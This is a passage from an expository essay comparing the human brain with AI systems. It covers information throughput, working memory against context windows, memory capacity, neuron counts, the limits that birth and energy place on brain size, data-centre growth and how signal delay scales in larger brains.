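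Zheng and Meister reply that much of this detail is an illusion. People see sharply only within a few degrees of where they are looking, and the rest of the scene seems sharp because they can look there whenever they like. Dinner guests who close their eyes find it hard to describe the room. Against the idea that the brain absorbs the detail unconsciously, they cite kittens raised among vertical stripes. The stripes changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex, but narrowing the range of orientations from 180 degrees to 40 conveys only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This example is less convincing than the rest of their case, because it shows only that the brain can learn one simple statistic from very few bits. Learning to ride a bicycle may take many more, and nobody has counted them.

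A low output rate also doesn't mean that little work went into the output. A grandmaster who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit a second. A language model that writes 75 words a second produces about 375 bits a second by the method used for the typist, but that rate doesn't measure whether the words are worth reading.

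### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records signals from the brain and translates them into commands for a machine. Some developers hope it will also let healthy people communicate with machines faster than they can by typing or speaking. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has said that "we have a bandwidth problem". Zheng and Meister say he "could just use a telephone", because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second.

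Existing devices are slower than that. The P300 speller, a well-established design, flashes groups of characters in a grid of 36 and detects the brain response that follows about 300 milliseconds after the wanted character lights up. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates that a perfect selection carries log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits, and takes at least 1.5 to 3 seconds. The maximum is therefore between 1.7 and 3.4 bits a second, or below 1 if each character counts for 1 bit, as in the typing example. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 0.32 to 0.47 bits a second for a device that needs no surgery, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 for an ordinary mouse.

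Implants do better. Zheng and Meister cite one that decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another that decodes attempted speech at 62 words a minute, about half a good typist's speed. These are great gains for paralysed people who can't speak. But no implant they cite is faster than a good typist, so we can't tell from these results whether a better one would let people express thoughts faster than they can talk.

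Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, argues that the gains from adding electrodes to brain interfaces will taper off. More electrodes give a clearer picture of what a person is trying to do, which reduces errors and saves effort, so the early improvements can be large. But the signals also include words the person is only considering and movements they are about to cancel. The person has to choose and confirm a decoded word before it counts as something they have said. As the equipment improves, forming and confirming the thought takes up a growing share of the remaining time. Jiang concludes that interfaces are unlikely to speed up human expression by orders of magnitude.

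This is a reasoned prediction, not an experimental result. Jiang allows that people may form plans faster than they can express them, since every existing measurement comes from people using ordinary bodies. The memory and speedcubing figures are evidence against a much faster internal rate, because they measure intake with hardly any movement and are still near 10 bits a second.

### Working memory and chunks

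People have to keep several things in mind to follow even one line of thought. They hold these in working memory, which is small. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on giving machines human limits, still uses that figure, but many psychologists now prefer a lower one. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that people reach seven by silently repeating the items or grouping them, and that the capacity is about four when an experiment prevents both.

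In a common form of the experiment, a screen shows *N* coloured squares for a tenth of a second and then goes blank. About a second later, one square comes back, and the viewer says whether its colour has changed. Suppose the viewer remembers *K* of the squares and guesses about the others, answering "changed" with probability *g*. If the colour has changed, the viewer reports a change with probability

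*H* = *K*/*N* + (1 − *K*/*N*)*g*

If it hasn't, the viewer wrongly reports one with probability

*F* = (1 − *K*/*N*)*g*

Subtracting the false-alarm rate *F* from the hit rate *H* removes the effect of guessing, so the number of squares remembered is *K* = *N*(*H* − *F*), where *N* is the number shown. A viewer who sees eight squares, detects 70% of the changes and reports a change in 20% of the trials without one has remembered 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4 squares. As the number of squares shown grows, *K* rises to about three or four and then levels off.

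This capacity is measured in chunks, which are groups of items that long-term memory already ties together. The ten letters N-A-T-O-B-B-C-U-S-A are much easier to hold in mind as NATO, BBC and USA. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed the effect with chess players in 1973. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could put back about 16 of roughly 25 pieces, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner, because the familiar groups were gone.

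Practice can make chunks very large. Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon trained a student for more than 200 hours, and the number of digits he could repeat rose from seven to about 80. He was a keen runner and turned groups of digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, near the record for a mile. When tested with letters, he could repeat only about six. He had learned to use his long-term memory for digits, but his working memory had not grown.

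Some researchers doubt that working memory has a fixed number of slots. They see it as a limited resource that people divide among however many items they have to remember. They point out that people recall a colour less precisely when they have to remember two colours instead of one, which is already well below four. On this view, four is roughly where the memories become too vague to use. On either view, people can work with only a few things at once.

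This limit affects reasoning as well as recall. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the values of all the others, so nobody could break the problem into parts. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five.

Bostrom suggested in 2014 that a mind with a larger working memory might grasp intuitively some relationships that people have to work out by slow calculation. Halford's result is consistent with this. The number of possible relations also grows much faster than the number of items, since four items form 6 pairs and 20 items form 190. But people get around the limit by using pen and paper and by inventing concepts that pack many facts into one chunk. The concept of inflation, for example, lets people reason about millions of prices as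 if they were one thing. A larger working memory would therefore help most with problems that are hard to condense in this way, and nobody knows how many important problems are.

### Context windows

The nearest equivalent to working memory in a language model is the context window, the text that the model can draw on as it produces the next token. In 2026, leading models commonly have windows of about a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. The context window is a different kind of store from working memory, so its size can't be compared directly with the human limit of four chunks.

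As a model reads, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce a new token, the layer compares a third list, the query, with all the earlier keys. It weights each earlier token by how well its key matches and passes on the weighted average of the values. The model can therefore consult the whole text at every step, which no human reader can do with a book. Storing the keys and values takes a lot of memory. A model with 100 layers that stores eight keys and eight values for each token in each layer, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers, needs about 400 kilobytes per token, or 400 gigabytes for a million tokens. Developers use various methods to reduce this.

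A context window is therefore more like an open book with an excellent index than like working memory. The model keeps all of the text, relevant or not, while working memory holds the few things a person has selected and is using. The equivalent of working memory's four chunks would be the number of separate facts a model can combine in one step of reasoning, and the length of the window doesn't measure that.

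Early long-context models could take in more text than they could reliably use. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models answered questions better when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input than when it was in the middle. In the worst cases, one model did worse than it did with no documents. Newer models are much better at finding a single passage, so the harder tests now require them to combine facts from many places. A model can also write down intermediate results and reread them, as a person does on paper, but much faster.

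Even with these qualifications, the model has an advantage. A programmer has to remember roughly where a function is in a large program and then look it up, while a model with the program in its context can use the function's exact text immediately. For work that depends on getting many details exactly right, this may matter more than thinking faster.

### Long-term memory

Estimates of what a person stores over a lifetime differ far more than those for working memory. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer based his on behavioural experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took tests sensitive enough to detect faint memories. People gained about 2 bits a second whatever the material. Seventy years of 16-hour days contain about 1.5 billion seconds, so this rate gives about 3 billion bits before subtracting what is forgotten. Landauer's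 several estimates were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

Estimates from anatomy are much larger. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a small piece of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images and looked for axons that formed two synapses on the same dendrite. The two synapses had the same history of activity, so any difference in size between them showed how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. These differences were small, while sizes across the whole sample varied about 60-fold. The team calculated that a synapse could have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Zheng and Meister round this to 5 bits and multiply by 10¹⁴ synapses to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. *Evolution of the human brain* gives a lower capacity of 1.25 × 10¹² bytes, or 10¹³ bits.

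| Basis of the estimate | Bits |
|---|---|
| What people retain in memory tests, over a lifetime | 10⁹ |
| 10 bits a second for 100 years, with no sleep or forgetting | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Storage capacity in *Evolution of the human brain* | 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

Landauer's figure and the highest one differ by a factor of 500,000, mainly because they measure different things. The highest figure, based on the synapse count, estimates capacity, like the size of a disk. It assumes that every combination of synapse strengths is possible and would make a working brain. Landauer estimated how much is stored, like the size of the files on the disk, and counted only what people could show on a test. The brain also uses many of its synapses for seeing, moving and keeping the body running, which a test of what someone remembers from a text doesn't measure.

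The brain may also store each memory wastefully. Zheng and Meister conclude that it has plenty of room for inefficient storage and heavy duplication. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because they have far more capacity than they need. Cook speculates that cells keep long-term memories in the nucleus rather than in synapses. Memories can last for decades, yet most of the spines in the hippocampus, the tiny outgrowths on which many synapses sit, are replaced every two weeks or so. Few neuroscientists accept Cook's idea, but if he were right, the number of synapses would be a poor guide to how much people can remember.

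The knowledge stored in a language model can be compared with the knowledge stored in a person. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 × 10¹² bits, about 2,000 times Landauer's figure for a person, although it has only a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Bostrom wrote that people may never fill their long-term memory because they take in information so slowly. Even a century of intake at 10 bits a second would use less than a hundredth of the lowest capacity in the table, which supports his view.

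## Birth, energy and growth as limits on brain size

Bostrom's list of machine advantages also includes the number of computing elements. In a brain, the skull and the body's energy supply limit that number. Elephants and many whales have brains much heavier than the 1.4-kilogram human brain, so larger brains are physically possible. Researchers have looked to childbirth, diet and the demands of raising children to explain the limit on human brain size.

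### Counting neurons

Most papers give the human brain 86 billion neurons. The number comes from a 2009 study in which Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues broke brain tissue down into a liquid full of loose cell nuclei, marked the nuclei that came from neurons and counted samples under a microscope. They had four brains, all from men between 50 and 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated how much anyone can infer from so few. The 95% confidence interval for an average is

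*m* ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

where *m* is the average of the sample, *s* its standard deviation, *n* the number of brains and *t* a factor that grows as the sample shrinks. Here *m* is 86.1 billion, *s* is 8.1 billion and *t* is 3.18, which gives a margin of 13 billion either way. The true average for men could therefore be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

Goriely found only one other count of whole human brains, in which five women aged 71 to 84 had an average of 67 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Their brains were lighter than the men's, but scaling the average up in proportion to weight brings it only to 79 billion. Among the five women, the heavier brains didn't have more neurons. Goriely concludes that the average could lie between 61 and 99 billion. That range is still narrow enough to compare people with other species or with computers.

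About 16 billion of these neurons are in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Three studies found averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each, some people had at least twice as many as others. Most of the remaining neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
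|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 61–99 billion | about 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | about 28 billion | about 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | roughly 3 kg | no count | about 37 billion |

The chimpanzee's total is a prediction from other primates, and its cortical figure comes from a single hemisphere. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that the elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a human's, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps because the trunk needs fine control. The elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

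Herculano-Houzel has argued from such counts that people owe their abilities to having more cortical neurons than any other animal. But Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the pilot whale's cortex has more than twice as many neurons as a human's. They extrapolated from cell counts in thin slices. Herculano-Houzel doubts such high figures because whales descend from hoofed animals, whose large cortices contain few neurons. If the whale count is right, the number of cortical neurons can't fully explain human abilities.

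### Why primates pack more neurons into a brain

A bonnet monkey's brain has almost twice as many neurons per gram as a pig's. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports 3.8 billion neurons in the monkey's 62-gram brain and 2.2 billion in the pig's 68-gram brain. The two brains have nearly the same number of other cells, 4.9 billion in the monkey and 4.6 billion in the pig.

The difference between rodents and primates widens as brains grow. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that the volume of the cortex's grey matter increases with its number of neurons, *N*, as *N*^1.587 in rodents and as *N*^0.918 in primates. A rodent cortex with ten times the neurons therefore has about 39 times the grey matter volume, and a primate cortex only about 8 times.

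The reason is neuron size. In most mammals, neurons get bigger on average as a species evolves more of them. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* proposes that the first primates lost this link in the cortex and the cerebellum, so later primates could add neurons there without their neurons getting bigger.

A rodent could hardly have reached the human count of 86 billion neurons just by growing a larger brain. A rat has about 200 million neurons in a 2-gram brain, so a rodent with the human count would have 430 times as many. If its whole brain grew as rodent grey matter does, it would be 430^1.587, or about 15,000, times as heavy, which is 30 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel got 35 kilograms in 2009 from a rule fitted to whole brains. Her calculation extends that rule far beyond living rodents, since even the capybara, the largest, has a brain of only about 75 grams. Still, either estimate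 is several times the weight of a sperm whale's brain, the heaviest known.

The limit on dense packing thus came from rodent evolution, not from neurons themselves. Humans inherited the dense packing of primates and have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

### Birth

In 1960, the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described what he called the obstetrical dilemma. Walking upright favoured a compact pelvis, and a baby has to pass through the ring of bone inside it. When brains later grew, the head became a tight fit. Washburn suggested that babies evolved to be born at an earlier stage of development, which solved the problem. A newborn human's brain is 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates, according to *Take it to the limit* (Cordey,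 Webb and Haeusler, 2023).

In 2012, Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed instead that labour starts when the fetus, which needs more energy every week, would push the mother past the rate of energy use she can sustain. People can't indefinitely spend energy at much more than twice their resting rate, and Dunsworth's group put the ceiling for a pregnant woman at about 2.1 times. If they are right, a wider pelvis would not have allowed longer pregnancies or bigger newborn brains.

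The ceiling came from measurements of 12 British women. Cordey and colleagues collected 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries and found peak rates from 1.86 to 2.39 times the resting rate. In four of the studies, the peak was above the supposed ceiling. On average, energy use kept rising towards birth. They also calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks to reach the ceiling, well above the usual birth weight of about 3.5 kilograms. Mothers of twins also supply more energy than one fetus needs. Two of the three authors have defended the obstetrical dilemma elsewhere, but the birth-weight calculation is hard to dismiss. The energy account still has supporters. *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy*, a 2026 review, treats the mother's metabolism and her pelvis as joint limits.

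Washburn's account is weak on walking, because it implies that women with wider hips use more energy to walk, and several small studies found no such effect. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, reanalysed the data from one of these studies and found a weak effect. Martin Haeusler and colleagues had earlier reanalysed another study and also found a weak effect. Grunstra and colleagues argue that other pressures also keep the birth canal narrow, above all the strain that a wider opening puts on the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle that holds up the organs and, in pregnancy, the fetus.

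The largest test so far supports them. Xu, Kun and colleagues, in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (2025), used software to measure pelvises in X-ray scans of 31,115 British adults and compared the measurements with the participants' genes and health records. People with narrower birth canals had more obstructed labours and emergency caesareans. Those with wider canals walked more slowly and had more prolapse and incontinence, but less back pain. Pelvic shape had no detectable link with the length of pregnancy, contrary to the idea that a narrow pelvis led to earlier births. The genes associated with a wide birth canal overlapped with those for a wide head, which suggests that the two evolved together and eased the conflict. These are correlations in one modern population with good medical care, so they are only an indirect guide to past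 selection.

Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, reconstructed Neanderthal pelvises and found that the parts involved in walking differ from ours, but the female birth canal is about the same size. They also found that living women have wider pelvic canals than men even though, for a pelvis of the same size, their hip joints are no further apart. The balls of women's hip joints are smaller, which leaves more room between them. Both results also suggest that the main conflict is between birth and the pelvic floor, although the sample included only three adult Neanderthals.

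Tight births also occur in animals that neither walk upright nor have large brains. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) compared newborn heads with birth canals in 29 primate species. Humans had the tightest fit of any ape, but squirrel monkeys and bushbabies had a tighter one. In one captive colony of squirrel monkeys, 16% of infants were stillborn.

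Natural selection can leave some births obstructed even when it is working well. Each extra millimetre of room in the birth canal slightly increases the risk to the pelvic floor, while a canal slightly too small can kill both mother and child. Suppose that each standard deviation of extra room reduces a mother's expected number of offspring by 5%, and that a mother whose baby doesn't fit leaves no offspring. Reproductive success is then highest when mothers have, on average, about two standard deviations of spare room, but ordinary variation still leaves about 2% of them with too little. Biologists call this the cliff-edge model. It is theoretical, but it explains how a dangerous mismatch could persist for so long.

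Caesareans have removed much of the danger of birth. *Shouldn’t Giving Birth Be (Reasonably) Easy?* (Taubes, 2026) reports that they now account for about a third of American births and perhaps a fifth of births worldwide. According to Origo's *Sokkal durvább a császármetszés hatása, mint hittük* (2026), one mathematical model estimates that they have increased the share of mothers whose pelvis is too narrow by up to 20% since the 1950s, for example from 3% to 3.6%. Many researchers think evolution needs more time to produce such a change. Caesareans let babies with bigger heads survive birth, but average brain size would rise over the generations only if people with bigger brains had more children.

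The limit that birth places on brain size depends on the shape of the pelvis, so it does not apply to all mammals. Whales, for example, have no bony ring around the birth canal. The limit also restricts the newborn's brain, not the adult's. A human brain more than triples in size after birth, so a narrow pelvis mostly shifts growth into childhood, when other people have to provide the food for it.

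### Energy

An adult's brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*. A resting adult uses roughly 80 watts, so the brain's share is about 16 watts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25 watts for the brain. The brain uses most of this energy to pump ions back across cell membranes.

The brain uses a far larger share of the body's resting energy in children than in adults. In 2014, Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues combined scans of the brain's glucose use with measurements of its volume. They estimated that the brain uses more than half of a newborn's resting energy and about two-thirds at the age of four or five.

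The human brain has tripled in volume in about two million years, and the extra tissue needed energy even when food was scarce. In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler noted that people at rest use about as much energy for their weight as other mammals do, so some other tissue must have shrunk to offset the brain's extra energy use. They calculated that a human brain is about 850 grams heavier than a typical primate of our size would have, and a human gut about 780 grams lighter. Gut tissue uses slightly more energy per gram than brain tissue, so the smaller gut saves about as much energy as the larger brain adds, roughly 9.5 watts. Richer food, such as meat, would have made the smaller gut possible. They called this explanation the expensive-tissue hypothesis.

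Tests in other animals have given mixed results. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that bigger brains go with smaller guts in the cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika. Guppies bred for larger brains also developed smaller guts, and Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, found that these fish neither ate more eagerly nor digested their food better to compensate. But *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* found no trade-off between brain size and gut length in small mammals, though it did find smaller brains in two groups of rodents living at high altitude, where oxygen and fuel are scarcer.

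Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, tested mice from a line bred for a high resting metabolism. These mice had ordinary-sized brains and larger guts, yet did better on cognitive tasks than other mice. An animal may be able to support a more capable brain by taking in more energy, without shrinking other organs.

Humans also seem to have increased their total energy use. Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported in 2016 that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees after adjusting for body size, which undercuts Aiello and Wheeler's starting assumption. A 20-watt brain needs about 410 kilocalories a day, so the extra energy would cover nearly all of it. A smaller gut may also have freed energy for the brain, but it wasn't the only source.

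Neurons will always need energy to fire, and physics determines how little energy any computer could use. But the amount our ancestors could spare for their brains depended on their circumstances, and modern food has almost completely removed that limit for anyone who has enough to eat. A second brain's worth of tissue would need about as much energy each day as 110 grams of dry pasta provides.

### Growth and childhood

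Growing a brain also takes years. The brain's demand for energy peaks at about the age when a child's body is growing most slowly, and Kuzawa and colleagues suggest that the body grows slowly then because the brain is using so much of the available energy.

This delay means that parents have to feed their children for longer. At an average of 2,000 kilocalories a day, a child eats about 13 million kilocalories by the age of 18. In the foraging societies that Hillard Kaplan and colleagues studied, people ate more than they produced until their late teens. Young chimpanzees find most of their own food soon after weaning, at around five, and their mothers wait five or six years between births. Human foragers typically wait three or four years, so a mother often has several children who can't yet feed themselves.

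She can manage this only with help from fathers, grandmothers and others. Biologists call this cooperative breeding, and *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* places it early in human evolution. The review also notes that a mother's sustained energy use peaks during breastfeeding, not pregnancy. Help with food after birth could therefore have eased a tighter energy limit than any in pregnancy.

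The burden on parents depends on circumstances, and cheap food, schools and paid childcare have eased it. The time a child's brain takes to mature is harder to reduce. Brain cells need years to grow their connections and insulate their axons, and the child needs those same years to learn. No surgery or diet has shortened this period, and people in rich countries now spend longer in education than their grandparents did. A larger brain might also have other problems, such as longer signal delays between its parts, and the link between brain size and test scores in people is modest.

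### Adding machines

A company that wants a bigger computer can buy more chips and put up another building. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with chips and servers that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research institute, bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and chip counts, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

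At 20 watts each, 1,037 megawatts would run about 52 million human brains. This comparison overstates the data centre's capacity, because chips use far more energy than a brain for what may be the same work. Comparing computing power gives a lower figure. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, which is more likely than not according to Coefficient Giving's report, then one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, is roughly equal to one brain. When New Carlisle first became the largest site, in June 2025, it had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 300,000 brains on that estimate. A data centre also usually runs many separate jobs, so it is more like many workers than one enormous brain.

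The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it triples in about 11 months, whereas the human brain took two million years to triple in size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Electricity is one limit on this growth. At a site like New Carlisle, cooling and other losses add about 20% to the power the chips use, for a total of about 1,240 megawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor supplies. New power stations and grid connections often take longer to build than the data centre itself, so some companies have installed their own gas turbines. Chips are another limit, because only a few factories can make the most advanced processors and the fast memory they need.

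The third is money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of the largest sites at tens of billions of dollars each. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, 84% more than in 2024, according to Quartz (2026), and planned to spend well over $600 billion in 2026.

If the largest site's computing power kept doubling every seven months for another five years, it would grow about 380-fold. Even if chips became ten times as efficient in that time, the site would need nearly 40,000 megawatts. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach only 2,263 megawatts in 2028, a little over twice New Carlisle's present capacity.

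## Wiring and signal delay in larger brains

A bigger brain needs longer wiring because its parts are further apart. Signals between them arrive later unless they travel faster, and faster fibres take up more room. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

### What sets the speed of an axon

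*How the brain keeps time* explains that an axon conducts electricity much worse than a copper wire, and that the current inside it would soon die out if the axon didn't keep renewing the spike. Each renewal causes a short delay, so the signal travels faster when the current spreads further between renewals.

A wider axon carries signals faster because it offers less resistance to the current inside it. Myelin, a fatty insulation that supporting cells wrap around many axons, increases speed more. It reduces both current leakage and the charge needed to change the voltage. The axon renews the spike only at regular gaps in the myelin. Signal speeds range from about 0.5 to 100 metres a second, depending on the axon's width and myelin.

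In the computer models of *Simulation insights on the compound action potential*, speed *v* in metres a second depends on width *d* in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as follows:

with myelin: *v* ≈ 4.3*d*

without myelin: *v* ≈ 0.47√*d*

Doubling the width of an axon without myelin therefore makes its signals about 40% faster (a factor of √2). It also doubles the area of membrane, so about twice as many ions cross with each spike, and pumping them back takes about twice the energy. The axon's cross-section quadruples. Doubling the signal speed requires an axon four times as wide, which takes up 16 times the room.

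The square-root rule comes from theory and from measurements on the large axons of invertebrates. *An Optimized Structure-Function Design Principle* cites evidence that speed is directly proportional to width in very fine, unmyelinated vertebrate axons. If so, widening these axons increases their speed more than the square-root rule predicts, but doubling the speed still takes four times the space.

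Myelin also takes up space. According to *Axonal structure-function relationships*, the axon is typically about 0.7 times as wide as the whole insulated fibre, so insulation fills about half of the fibre's cross-section (0.7² = 0.49). *Mechanisms of sodium channel clustering* explains that myelin speeds up only axons wider than about 0.2 micrometres. Axons much thinner than that would also start to misfire.

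### Fast and slow fibres in the human brain

Very few fibres reach Bostrom's top speed of 120 metres a second. If speed increases by 4.3 metres a second for each micrometre of width, an axon would have to be 28 micrometres wide to reach it. Older measurements suggest an increase of about 6 metres a second per micrometre, which would require a width of 20 micrometres. Some human fibres that run from the cortex to the spinal cord are as wide as 22 micrometres, according to *Recent advances in our understanding of the primate corticospinal system*, but they are rare. In the same tract in macaques, only about 3% of fibres are wider than 3 micrometres.

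Median axon diameters in human cortical white matter range from about 0.6 to 1 micrometre, according to *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing*. Myelinated axons of that width carry signals at roughly 3 to 6 metres a second. In *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus*, surgeons stimulated one area of the cortex, recorded from others, and got a higher speed of about 13 metres a second. That estimate is very uncertain, because distance explained less than 5% of the variation in arrival times. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* also notes that electrical recordings tend to pick up the fastest axons.

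Signals between the two hemispheres take from 3 to 300 milliseconds, according to *The brain timewise*. The fastest take under 5 milliseconds in all mammals, regardless of brain size, because larger brains have a few much thicker axons. Motor and sensory areas have most of these thick axons, at least in monkeys. *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger* reports thinner axons from the prefrontal cortex and the other association areas, which combine information from several senses and help with planning. The areas most important for abstract thought therefore have some of the slowest connections.

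The brain has no room for every axon to be thick. The corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the hemispheres, contains roughly 200 million axons and has a cross-section of about 7 square centimetres. If each axon were 20 micrometres wide, the cross-section would be about 630 square centimetres, around four times the area of a slice through the middle of the brain.

### White matter in larger brains

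White matter consists mainly of long-range axons, so its volume shows how much of a brain is wiring. If a brain doubles in length, width and height and its neurons stay as densely packed, it has eight times the volume and eight times as many neurons. If the neurons keep their long-range axons, there are eight times as many of these axons and each is twice as long, so they take up 16 times the space. Because 16 = 8^(4/3), white matter grows as the 4/3 power of grey matter. Zhang and Sejnowski correct for the thickness of the cortex and derive an exponent slightly below 4/3 for mammals in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*.

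This calculation assumes that axons stay the same width, so signals take twice as long to cross the brain. Keeping the delay constant would require axons twice as wide, even with myelin, and the wiring would then take up 64 times the space. Real brains fall between these two cases. In *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling*, Wang, Shultz and colleagues (2008) compared mammals from shrews to whales and found that larger brains have a greater share of wide axons with myelin. These axons carry some signals quickly but take up more space.

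In *Evolution of the human brain*, the neuroscientist Michel Hofman reviewed how the brains of monkeys, apes and humans change with size. He reported that cortical grey matter grows as brain volume to the power 0.985 and white matter as brain volume to the power 1.241, so doubling brain volume multiplies grey matter by 1.98 and white matter by 2.36. He predicted that a primate with a 3,000 cm³ brain, a little over twice the human size, would have about 1,470 cm³ of white matter. White matter would then make up about half of the brain, compared with about a third in people.

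Published figures for white matter's share of the brain differ partly because researchers divide by different volumes. Hofman divides by the whole brain and gets about 35% for humans. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, divide by the cerebrum, which excludes the cerebellum and brainstem, and get 48%. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* (Smaers, Schleicher and colleagues, 2010) reports a chimpanzee whose 130 cm³ of white matter made up 40% of its neocortex (including the white matter beneath it) but only 29% of its whole brain.

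The estimated growth rates also differ. Hofman's two exponents imply that white matter grows as grey matter to the power 1.26 (1.241/0.985). Smaers and colleagues found 1.18 in 18 species of monkeys and apes, and Ardesch and colleagues found 1.10 in 14 primate species. White matter outgrows grey matter in all three estimates, but a small difference in the exponent greatly changes extrapolations to brains larger than any living primate's.

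### Hofman's limit of 3,500 cubic centimetres

Hofman argued that a primate brain would reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cm³, or two to three times the human size. He started from the volume left over for the cerebellum, the brainstem and everything else outside the cortex and its white matter. If *V* is the volume of the whole brain in cubic centimetres, the remainder *R* is

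*R* = *V* − 0.503*V*^0.985 − 0.063*V*^1.241

The exponents are Hofman's, and the multipliers 0.503 and 0.063 reproduce his published peak.

| Whole brain (cm³) | Cortical grey matter | White matter | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (human) | 632 | 505 | 263 |
| 3,000 | 1,338 | 1,301 | 360 |
| 3,575 | 1,591 | 1,618 | 366 |
| 5,000 | 2,213 | 2,453 | 333 |
| 8,750 | 3,841 | 4,913 | about 0 |

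At the human size, each extra cubic centimetre of brain consists of about 0.44 cm³ of grey matter, 0.45 cm³ of white matter and 0.11 cm³ of everything else. White matter's share of each addition rises as the brain grows. At 3,575 cm³, grey and white matter together account for all the extra volume, so the volume of everything else stops growing. Beyond that size it shrinks, reaching zero at about 8,750 cm³. Hofman concluded that a primate with a very large brain might become worse at combining information despite having more cortical neurons.

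His conclusion depends on treating the volume of the other structures as a measure of processing capacity. The calculation doesn't include how fast signals travel, how often neurons fire or how well the animal thinks. The cortex also keeps growing past the peak. Because a brain needs its cerebellum and brainstem, the model shows that the primate plan can't continue unchanged to 8,750 cm³, but not that thinking would be at its best at 3,575 cm³.

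Small changes in the numbers also move the peak a long way. At 3,000 cm³, the formula gives 1,301 cm³ of white matter, not the 1,470 that Hofman predicted in the same review. Changing the coefficient from 0.063 to 0.071 reproduces his prediction but moves the peak to about 2,100 cm³. If white matter instead grew from its human value at the rate that Smaers and colleagues found, the peak would be near 9,000 cm³. Their margin of error, from 1.06 to 1.30, includes Hofman's rate, so the data can't settle which peak is right. With the lower exponent of 1.10, the peak would be more than a hundred times the human size.

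Sperm whscale brains are about five times the size of ours, according to the Bostrom passage on AI Impacts, which puts them well above Hofman's peak. They show that a mammal can live with a brain that large, but they don't refute his model, because they aren't primates and their brains follow different growth rules.

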